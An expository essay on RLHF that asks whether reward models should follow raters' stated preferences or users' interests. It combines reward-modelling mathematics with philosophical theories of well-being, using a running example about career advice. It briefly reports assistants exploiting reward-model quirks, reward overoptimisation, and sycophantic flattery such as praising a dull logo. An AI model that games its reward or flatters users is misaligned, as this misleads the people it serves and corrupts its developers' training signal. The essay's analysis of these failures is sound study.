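# Preferences or interests as the reward when AI systems learn from human feedback

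## How human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare replies, a statistical model learns to predict which reply they will choose, and the system then learns to write replies that the model predicts people will choose. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for Claude. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. The AI researcher Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The choice between them depends on what readers prefer, unlike a question about who is president, which has a right answer.

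Developers use the score that an assistant learns to raise as a proxy for whether it does people good, or at least gives them what they want. These two aims usually agree. Someone who asks for a bread recipe, for example, wants one that works and benefits from getting it. The aims conflict when a person likes a reply that is bad for them. Developers then have to decide whether the reward should follow people's preferences or their interests, meaning whatever makes their lives go better.

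Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should leave her job to start a business. Reply A praises the plan and encourages her to begin. Reply B names the plan's main risk, that her savings may run out before the business earns enough to live on. If 100 people read both replies and 73 choose A, RLHF converts their choices into a number that shapes what the assistant tells the next person with a similar question.

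### From comparisons to a score

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). There, 5,000 human labels took about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the procedure its standard form for chat assistants. For this project, called InstructGPT, OpenAI employed about 40 contractors. They first wrote sample answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the rankings produced far more comparisons than there were prompts. Raters preferred the replies of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3,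 which had 175 billion.

The comparisons go into a reward model. This is a language model with a new output layer, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a reply instead of predicting the next word. To connect those numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

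P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model means using the raters' choices to find the scores in this formula. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability that the model assigns to the reply the rater chose, then adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of that probability. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the fit is best when the formula returns 0.73. That happens when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99.

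Only the difference between two replies' scores is meaningful. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so scores of 1 and 0 fit Mara's raters as well as scores of 6 and 5. A high score also doesn't show that a reply is good, since the winner of a comparison may be the less bad of two poor replies.

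In practice, no developer collects 100 votes on Mara's question. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. The reward model compensates by finding patterns across thousands of prompts. If raters tend to choose encouraging replies to people who ask about diets, novels and marathons, the model will probably reward encouragement when Mara asks about her business, even though no rater saw her question. Its predictions are rough. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and 70% of those made by other raters, which is about as often as one rater agreed with another.

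### Training against the score

The assistant now practises. It receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without restraint, this process finds the reward model's mistakes. Lambert mentions assistants that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model happens to score them highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from its starting point:

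objective = average score − β × drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares the probabilities that the new and starting models assign to the same replies, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer chooses the weight β.

Lambert shows that the best possible assistant under this objective gives each reply with probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β). Suppose that in Mara's case the starting model gives A and B equally often, and ignore all other replies. With β at 1, the ideal assistant gives A 73% of the time, which matches the vote. That share rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and passes 99.99% with β at 0.1. With a weak penalty, the 27 people who chose B therefore lose almost all their influence. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

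Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. It solves the same mathematical problem, so it also leaves open what the comparisons mean.

Developers now train assistants by combining RLHF with imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. No program can check the advice to Mara in that way, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

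### What the score stands for

The target of training is whatever the developers ultimately want it to serve, such as users' well-being. A reward proxy, such as the score from a reward model, is a measurable quantity that training raises in place of the target. Under heavy optimisation, the proxy and the target tend to improve together at first, but later the proxy keeps rising while the target gets worse. Lambert links this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained an assistant against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

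The experiment tests the link between the score and the raters' choices. But the raters may choose differently from Mara, and Mara may choose something that does not benefit her. More data and better reward models solve neither problem. Even a perfect reward model would predict only that 73 of 100 raters choose A, not whether A was the better thing to tell her.

How serious this is depends on how one understands a preference. On one view, preferences themselves are what matters. An assistant serves people by giving them what they prefer, and the only possible errors are errors of measurement, such as a careless click. On a rival view, a preference is evidence of something else, as a patient's report of feeling well is evidence of health. The report deserves weight, but a blood test can outweigh it. Someone who holds this second view will ask how the raters could know whether Mara's business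 would survive, and will discount their 73 votes if they couldn't have known. On the first view, there is no such reason to discount the votes, and if Mara regrets her decision a year later, her regret is one more preference to weigh against her earlier one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject approaches that treat preferences as basic, which they call "preferentist". They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, which a ranking does not capture. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) grants only that satisfying the preferences people reveal in their behaviour may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) are also cautious in a more technical paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and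 Human Feedback*, where they treat a reward model as something to optimise against rather than an accurate picture of human values.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each reply has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect this strength with some random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the more general assumption behind it, known as Boltzmann rationality, that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its expected value to the chooser. Random errors average out over many votes, but systematic errors remain. If raters lean towards reply A because its praise is pleasant to read, the fitting procedure counts that lean as part of A's strength, because a list of choices doesn't show whether raters liked the praise or judged the plan sound.

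Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that raters' answers often do not express preferences at all. A 73–27 split might come from people who each lean mildly towards A, in which case training on it is defensible. It might also come from raters who understand "helpful" differently, some as emotionally supportive and others as informative. Or some raters might have no opinion and click because the task requires an answer. All of these produce the same score, and the usual dataset is little help in telling them apart. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, it typically contains the prompt, the two replies and a label for the winner. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that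 people have stable preferences where one reply is plainly better than another. They are concerned about questions that depend on values, and Mara's question is close to those.

### Whose preferences enter the data

The people who rate replies are often not the people who use them. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most of the prompts whose replies they judged came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors could not see the setting where a reply would appear. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the inference could be wrong.

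A rater who reads Mara's question may not know how much she has saved or how badly she wants to leave, and will not lose a salary if the advice is poor. This distance can distort the rater's choice in either direction. A rater with no pride invested in the plan may find it easier than Mara would to choose the unwelcome reply, but may also choose the more pleasant one because the rater has nothing at stake. Lambert mentions the question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. Using different people for the two tasks might reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the evidence does not warrant.

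A paid rater's choice also reflects the employer's wishes. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and selected contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' own rankings. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The same rater could choose A under the first instructions and B under the second without changing their mind about Mara. A developer could also ask raters which reply Mara would like, or which would leave her better off, and this would change the target without changing the formula or the training.

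Users can supply the data themselves. Chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. These answers are stated preferences. Developers can also infer revealed preferences from what users do, such as whether they ask for a new reply or close the tab. Mara then rates the advice she receives, so the rater and the user are the same person. But she usually rates it moments after reading, long before she finds out how her decision turned out. Business customers have interests too. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a company that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

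Language models increasingly do the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a model decides which of two replies fits them better. A newer practice gives each prompt its own rubric, a weighted checklist that a judge model applies. A rubric for Mara's question might award points to a reply that names the main risk and deduct points from one that only flatters her. The preferences in such data come first from whoever wrote the principles or the rubric, and the judge model adds errors when it interprets them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are biased but have little noise. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture of the two they use.

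### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things with which an AI system could align. In the simple case of one person and one system, they are:

- **Instructions:** what the person tells the system to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** what the person means it to do.
- **Revealed preferences:** what the person's behaviour shows that he or she prefers.
- **Informed preferences:** what the person would want if rational and informed.
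- **Interests:** what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
- **Values:** what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Mara asked whether to leave her job, and both replies respond to that question, so her instructions and intentions don't settle which one to reward. The dispute over the reward is about preferences, interests and values.

Gabriel's list has no separate entry for the ratings that RLHF depends on. Its entry for preferences covers what a system can infer from behaviour, whereas a rater reports that one reply is better than another. Ouyang and colleagues placed InstructGPT under intentions because their raters tried to work out what users meant. Ratings can also fit under other entries, depending on what the developer asks raters to judge.

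Preferences, informed preferences and interests each have weaknesses as the reward. People can prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or short-sightedness, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Informed preferences correct for missing facts and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly, and Gabriel adds that a well-informed and rational person can still want something self-destructive. An assistant that served people's interests would not help with self-harm, but its developer would have to decide what is good for people. An act can also be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as theft can be. Gabriel ends by favouring fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

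These options lead to different rewards for Mara's question. A developer who optimises stated preferences rewards A, because most raters chose it. A developer who optimises informed preferences asks which reply Mara would choose if she knew, for example, how long similar businesses take to make a profit. A developer who optimises interests asks which reply would leave her better off, and might reward B even if a fully informed Mara still preferred A. Instead of making these calculations, a developer who uses agreed principles would apply a rule that the people affected could accept in advance, perhaps that an assistant must mention a serious risk to anyone who asks about a decision of this size. Of the four options, optimising interests depends most directly on a theory of what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers have proposed several such theories.

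## Theories of what is good for a person

A person's well-being is how well life goes for that person. Theories of well-being try to identify what is good for someone in itself, and not just as a means to something else. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), an introduction from the Happier Lives Institute, gives wealth as an example of a mere means. A salary, for instance, is useful because of what it brings the person who earns it. Well-being also differs from moral goodness, since a donation to charity may be morally good whether or not it benefits the donor.

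Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three families, following Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists believe that pleasure is what makes a life go well. Desire theorists believe the same of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some social scientists prefer an account based on a person's overall satisfaction with life, and hybrid theorists combine elements of the other views.

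The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates two questions that a theory has to answer: which things are good for people, and what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist may agree that an evening with friends is good for Mara, the hedonist because it gives her pleasure and the desire theorist because she wanted it. People who disagree about the theory can therefore still agree on much of the data about what is good for people.

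### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. They count every kind of enjoyment as pleasure, from eating a good meal to finishing a novel. They argue that agony is bad for people because of how it feels, and that it is hard to see how something could make a person's life worse if they never felt any effect of it. Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden (2020) point out in *Introduction to the Philosophy of Well-Being* that a hedonist need not be selfish, because other people's happiness can matter as much as one's own.

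Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On this measure, the life of an oyster that feels only faint pleasure is better than eighty years of a fulfilling human life, if the oyster lives long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such awkward results by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, and he proposed to settle the ranking by asking people who had experienced both. For Mara's question, Mill's test would favour raters who have both held a steady job and run a business.

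The best-known objection comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone floating in its tank would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people don't want to plug in for life, usually because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they were writing it. Some might refuse because they have duties to others, but that reason disappears if they imagine being the last person alive. Philosophers still disagree about what the case proves. *What we learn from the experience machine*, a 2011 chapter, compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach inkblot because different readers find different arguments in it.

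Hedonists' best reply is to explain the reaction away. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in a book or a game. Someone who believes that reading and playing matter for their own sake will probably enjoy life more, even if the belief is false. This explains why people might refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, but it gives no independent reason to think hedonism is true.

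The same question arises on a small scale with AI assistants. Suppose Mara has started her business and shows the assistant a dull logo, which it calls brilliant. She is happy all day, and the logo doesn't affect her sales. A hedonist has no objection to the flattery as far as her well-being goes. But for the advice about her job, a hedonist may well prefer reply B, because the pleasure of reading reply A lasts a few minutes and the fear of debt could last for years.

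### Desire satisfaction

Desire theorists believe that people benefit from getting what they want, and most would add that stronger desires count for more. On the standard version, what the person wants has to actually happen, and feeling satisfied is neither necessary nor enough. If Mara wants her business to survive, she does not get what she wants by falsely believing that it is surviving. Desire theorists can therefore explain what is wrong with the experience machine, because a person in the machine who wants to write a novel has not written one.

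In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) argues that desire theorists can explain the appeal of rival theories. Almost everyone wants pleasure, knowledge and friendship, so these look like universal goods. If someone truly had no interest in friendship, denying that it benefits them would be at least as plausible as insisting that it does.

Some desires are bad to satisfy. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by counting only what people would want if they were fully informed. Heathwood's simpler answer is that eating the pie is good for the man in itself, but it makes him ill and so frustrates many of his other desires, such as going for a hike. Likewise, if Mara loves the praise in reply A, getting it does her a little good, but A is still the worse reply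 if it deprives her of more of what she will want later.

More information does not always remove a foolish desire. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a talented person whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. In a later version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows about all her other options. Critics say she is wasting her life. A desire theorist could answer that she would lose interest if she really understood her options. But Heathwood sees no reason why she must, and people who are sure she would may be assuming that counting grass is bad for her. A more consistent reply is to accept that if she is well informed and has no psychological disorder, this is the best life for her, although others may criticise it on moral or aesthetic grounds. A developer who accepts this reply has no reason based on her well-being to train an assistant to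 talk her out of it.

Other desires have little to do with the life of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. This hardly seems to make Parfit's own life go better. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. That excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win, even though a win does seem to benefit a devoted fan. Heathwood suggests instead that people benefit only if they know they got what they wanted. A drawback of this view is that an affair does no harm to a spouse who never learns of it or feels its effects. A few philosophers instead accept that the stranger's recovery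 benefits Parfit.

This problem matters for RLHF because a paid rater's choice is also a preference about a stranger's life. The rater picks A but never meets Mara or learns what happened to her. It is implausible that her receiving A is good for the rater. A desire theorist assessing Mara's well-being has to count Mara's desires, so the rater's choice can only be a guess at them.

### Two senses of wanting

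Desire theorists also have to say what it is to want something. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want something if they are disposed to try to get it, so whatever they freely choose is by definition what they wanted most. In the other sense, people want something if it genuinely attracts them, meaning that they find the prospect appealing and feel at least some enthusiasm for it. People often do things they don't want to do in this second sense, such as visiting a gloomy acquaintance out of duty. Heathwood argues that only desires in the second sense matter for well-being.

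In one of his examples, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of a pizza, but you claim to be full and let your friend have it, and you never regret the choice. You made a small sacrifice, yet in the behavioural sense you got what you most wanted, which suggests that you did what was best for yourself. Genuine attraction explains the sacrifice, since the slice appealed to you and giving it away did not.

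The distinction matters even more for compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, and nothing about turning on radios appeals to him. In Parfit's version, an addict wakes up every morning with a powerful desire for a drug that gives no pleasure, and always has a supply. If all behavioural desires counted, one could improve people's lives by addicting them to this drug, because they would satisfy a strong desire every day. Heathwood avoids this conclusion because, on his view, a drug with no appeal does the addict no good. He accepts that if the drug did appeal to the addict and had no other drawbacks, providing it would be like introducing someone to a new hobby.

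One might object that Heathwood excludes too much. A being might pursue goals without caring about them, and play chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did. Heathwood thinks winning a game would not be good for such a being, because winning does not appeal to it and losing would not bother it.

The comparisons in RLHF record wanting in the behavioural sense. A rater has to pick A or B and is taken to want whichever reply they pick. Heathwood observes that economists have favoured behavioural desire partly because choices make it measurable, but he replies that making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. The 73 votes for A count the same whether the raters found A delightful or cared about neither reply and were only following instructions.

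A thumbs-up that Mara gives unprompted is better evidence of attraction, although she may also give it out of habit or politeness. But it concerns the reply, while her strongest desires are probably about her work and her future. Her return visits are harder to interpret, because the usage log would be the same whether she looks forward to opening the app every morning or opens it the way Quinn's man turns on radios.

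### Objective lists and the engagement requirement

Objective list theorists think that people want friendship because it is good for them, and that desire theorists have this explanation backwards. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, and health. He thinks such a list matches what people hope for in their own lives and in the lives of those they love.

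Critics complain that these lists are arbitrary. Reichlin answers with a test that has five conditions:

- Most people want the good most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction that it gives is lasting.
- People who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Revenge fails the test because its satisfaction soon fades. Health passes even though healthy people seldom think about it, because they learn its value when they fall ill. Desires count in this test only as evidence. Nearly everyone wants friendship, which suggests that friendship is good, but this evidence would be weaker if people who found friendship were usually disappointed by it.

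A harder problem is that something supposedly good for a person may not appeal to them at all. Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*, argued that what is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. He thought it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's own good might fail to engage them in any such way. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and seems meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that her job, family and religion are nevertheless good for her in themselves.

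Philosophers disagree about how much engagement to require. On a strict view called the resonance constraint, something is good for a person only if that person values it. Fanciullo thinks this is too demanding. Babies and dogs probably don't value anything in the relevant sense, but their lives can go well or badly. The constraint would also imply, oddly, that if someone spent a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and games but happened not to value enjoyment, none of it would have made that life better than one spent staring at a wall.

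Fanciullo instead proposes an engagement constraint, which holds that something is good in itself for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling on their part. The feeling can be slight and need not be about the good itself. For example, people who place no value on friendship can still benefit from it if their friends bring them joy. Motivation without feeling is not enough. Ann is motivated to attend her pointless meetings, but she does not benefit from them.

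Theories in all three families can satisfy this constraint. Hedonism always does, because pleasure is a positive feeling. A desire theory does if it counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, as Heathwood's does. An objective list theory does if every item on its list involves feeling. This is arguably true of the philosopher Guy Fletcher's list, which consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. It is not true of Reichlin's list, because a person can know something without caring about it, and Reichlin believes that health and freedom benefit people who never notice they have them.

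Reichlin replies that most reasonable people come to appreciate the goods on his list once they have experienced them. He admits that a few may never do so, but says that this does not make the goods any less good. His reply works well for shy people who avoid friendship and later find that they like it, but less well for Ann, who already has experience of her job, family and religion. Reichlin could say that a manipulative family does not provide the good of close relationships. He could not give a similar answer about a person who has learned a great deal and still finds all of it dull.

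The engagement constraint applies only to what is good in itself, and a warning is usually a means to something else. Mara may therefore hate reading the warning about her savings in reply B and still benefit from it, because it protects things she cares about. The constraint does count against a reward that pushes her, supposedly for her own good, towards achievements that would never mean anything to her. Even a theorist who rejects the constraint can oppose such pressure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still object to all paternalism.

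### Life satisfaction and hybrid theories

Many social scientists measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. Life-satisfaction theories hold that well-being consists in this judgement. They are attractive because they let people decide how much their careers, families and health matter. Moorhouse and colleagues suggest that the life-satisfaction theory may be a global desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. A global desire theory would explain what is wrong with the addiction in Parfit's example, since few people want to live as addicts, however many cravings they would satisfy.

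The philosopher Michael Plant objects that such a theory makes a good life too easy to get. If people decide for themselves which aims count, they could make their lives go perfectly by adopting only trivial aims, such as having hair. A defender can reply that people don't choose what they want at will. Mara, for example, can't stop caring about her business just by deciding to. But people who can't get what they want may gradually learn to want less, and the theory has no obvious way to count this as a loss. The theory also seems to imply that dogs have no well-being, since dogs don't judge their lives as a whole. A defender could limit the theory to human adults. Some philosophers already accept different theories for different kinds of being.

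Hybrid theorists hold that goods such as friendship and knowledge benefit only people who enjoy or want them. This view meets Railton's requirement without treating every desire as equally worthwhile. The grass-counter is a difficult case if she loves her work. Counting grass is not on anyone's list of goods, so a strict hybrid theorist has to say that her joy does not benefit her. The theorist can add pleasure to the list, but then has to accept, as hedonists do, that a worthless activity can make a life go better.

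### From a theory to a reward

Moorhouse and colleagues pair two of these theories with measures that social scientists already use. They match hedonism with reports of how people feel from moment to moment, and global desire theory with life-satisfaction scores. The table below applies the same idea to all of the theories, using Mara's question as the example.

| Theory | Good evidence | A good reward for the advice to Mara |
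|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Reports of how she feels, over a long period | Her expected balance of pleasure over pain after the advice |
| Desire satisfaction (behavioural) | Her choices, including clicks and comparisons | How far she gets what she chooses, now and later |
| Desire satisfaction (genuine attraction) | Signs of enthusiasm or aversion, and whether the things that appeal to her come about | How far she gets what appeals to her, with more weight for stronger attraction |
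| Life satisfaction | Her overall judgement of her life | The expected change in that judgement |
| Objective list | Facts about her health, relationships, knowledge, achievements and autonomy | A weighted score for these goods |
| Hybrid | The same facts, plus signs that she enjoys or wants these goods | The same score, but only for goods that engage her |

Clicks appear in only one row, and even there a developer would have to compare Mara's thumbs-up with the choices she makes later. A desire theorist can therefore reject thumbs-up data on the grounds that they show too little about what Mara really wants. An objective list theorist can use such data without believing that preferences are valuable in themselves.

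Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, because people sometimes care about things other than their own good and sometimes have false beliefs about what would serve it. On their evidential view, preferences are still reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. In 1920, the economist A. C. Pigou similarly used people's desires, expressed in money, as an indirect measure of welfare, which he believed consists of states of consciousness. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself rather than as a measure of it.

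Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, finds that Hausman's later statement of the view assumes three things about people: they have true beliefs about their options, they are competent judges of what would be good for them, and they choose with their own well-being in mind. Paid raters do not meet the last condition, because they choose for someone else. Even if their instructions told them to aim at Mara's well-being, they would know too little about her situation. Mara knows her situation and cares about her own future, but she may not know how often businesses like hers fail.

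Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them, to judge when the conditions hold without first choosing a theory of well-being. Hersch objects that when a platitude already settles what is good for people, nobody needs to study their choices. When no platitude settles it, one has to reason from similar cases in which people's choices proved to be good evidence. Even if that works, Hersch argues, platitudes support other measures equally well, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy figures, and the evidential view gives no reason to trust choices over these. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) makes the related point that defenders of the view still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available.

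The measures will probably agree about a bread recipe, but they may not agree about Mara's question. Moorhouse and colleagues report that a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises day-to-day happiness. If reply B persuades Mara to keep a well-paid job that bores her, a developer who measures life satisfaction might conclude that B was good for her, while one who measures her daily mood might conclude that it was not. To decide which measure to trust, the developers would have to return to the dispute between theories, which the evidential view was meant to avoid.

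## The case for optimising stated preferences

A developer who optimises stated preferences trains an assistant to write the replies that people say they like better. Desire theorists can defend this policy, but so can people who treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for someone. They could argue that developers will make fewer serious mistakes by following people's reports than by trying to judge directly what is good for people.

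### Why follow what people say they want

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who overrule them have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but wrong for that person. An estimate of Mara's interests would have the same weakness. It might be based on statistics about how often new businesses fail, while Mara knows that two customers have already promised her work and that she dreads every Monday in her current job. Mill's argument doesn't apply to the failure rates, which Mara may not know, or to the choices of paid raters, who are outsiders too.

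Preferences are also easier to check than interests. A developer can hold back some comparisons and test whether the reward model predicts them, or ask the same person the same question a week later. Nobody can observe how Mara's life would have gone after the reply she didn't receive. Gabriel lists accessible data as an advantage of revealed preferences but mentions two difficulties. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people's behaviour gives little evidence about situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. Stated preferences ease the second difficulty, because a developer can ask raters to compare two replies about a house fire.

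Developers still need assumptions to infer preferences from the choices they observe. The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. One axiom is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. Raters' preferences drift while they work, depend on how the options are framed, and can be circular when the options are complex. Held-out comparisons can therefore show whether a reward model predicts raters' choices well, but not whether it infers the right preferences from them.

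Users can also correct an assistant that follows their preferences. If it misjudges what Mara wants, she can complain, and training on her complaint moves it towards what she asked for. Under an interest-based proxy, her complaint is only one piece of evidence, and a developer who trusts its estimate of her interests may discount it. A mistaken estimate could then persist despite years of objections. But users can correct only the faults they notice, and Mara won't mark reply A down for leaving out a risk she has never heard of.

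Finally, the developer does not have to rule on what a good life is. The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for them. A developer who accepts it can leave Mara to decide whether security matters more than independence, and so avoids one form of paternalism. The developer still makes some judgements when choosing the raters, writing their instructions and combining their answers. Harsanyi also meant the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, so his principle gives only partial support to training on raw thumbs-up data.

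### Harmful, malicious and adapted preferences

Gabriel objects that people can want things that harm them and can learn to want too little. Both objections apply to stated preferences as well as revealed ones. He adds that people may want to control or hurt others.

Gabriel attributes some self-harming preferences to ignorance, addiction, or severe hyperbolic discounting, which is a tendency to give the immediate present so much weight that one's choices reverse as a reward comes near. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. If this person gambles, he may ask an assistant at night for a way to win back his losses, give a high rating to a reply that offers one, and regret it the next morning.

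A defender can answer that the gambler has other preferences, which a developer can also ask about. On a calm afternoon he may want the assistant to refuse such requests at night. A reward that follows this standing instruction protects him and still gives him what he says he wants. This answer fails for someone who calmly and steadily wants to hurt themselves. A defender can then either accept the harm or forbid a short list of replies, such as instructions for self-injury. The list lets a judgement about interests override a preference, but the exception is narrow, and a developer can make it without estimating what is good for everyone who asks about a career or a diet.

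Preferences about other people cause a different problem. Gabriel's examples include people's beliefs about others' sexuality and private behaviour, and the wish to see someone fail painfully. RLHF is especially vulnerable to such preferences because a rater's choice shapes what the assistant tells other people. Raters who disapprove of same-sex relationships could choose replies that discourage a gay user from dating, and a reward model would learn from those choices as from any others.

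Harsanyi responded by excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that these hostile preferences should not count, but that all of the person's other preferences should. Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, could serve as a similar filter. A developer who applies such a filter judges what people may do to each other, but can still let Mara decide how to live her own life. The filter is harder to apply to real data, because a click on the discouraging reply looks the same whether the rater dislikes gay people or thinks the reply is better written. The developer could avoid much of this problem by counting only users' ratings of replies to their own questions, although a user who asks for help humiliating a colleague will still give high marks to a reply that helps.

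Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen the objection that some people learn to want too little. Suppose a cleaner whose employer pays her less than the legal minimum asks an AI system how to make her wages last the month. She may prefer a reply with cheap recipes to one that explains how to claim the missing pay, because she has stopped expecting anything better. Gabriel warns that an AI system responding to such preferences would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

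A defender might first tell the cleaner about her legal rights and then ask her again. If she still wants the recipes, perhaps because she fears losing the job, she has a reason that an outsider could easily miss. Adaptation is not always a sign of injustice either. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted to a loss, and it would be insulting to treat her love of chess as a symptom. But the cleaner's ratings and the chess player's look alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs some standard of what people are entitled to expect, and the preference data do not contain one. Of the three objections, this one most weakens the claim that developers can avoid such judgements.

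### What a vote leaves out

Even if everyone's preferences were harmless and well informed, comparisons would not record how much each person cares. Suppose three users compare replies A and B. Two of them gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and the third loses 5. If each user picks the reply that is better for them, A wins by two votes to one, but its total benefit relative to B is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. A reward model fitted to these votes scores A above B by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and the gap would be the same if the third user lost 500.

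*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. A company trains an assistant to help American high school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

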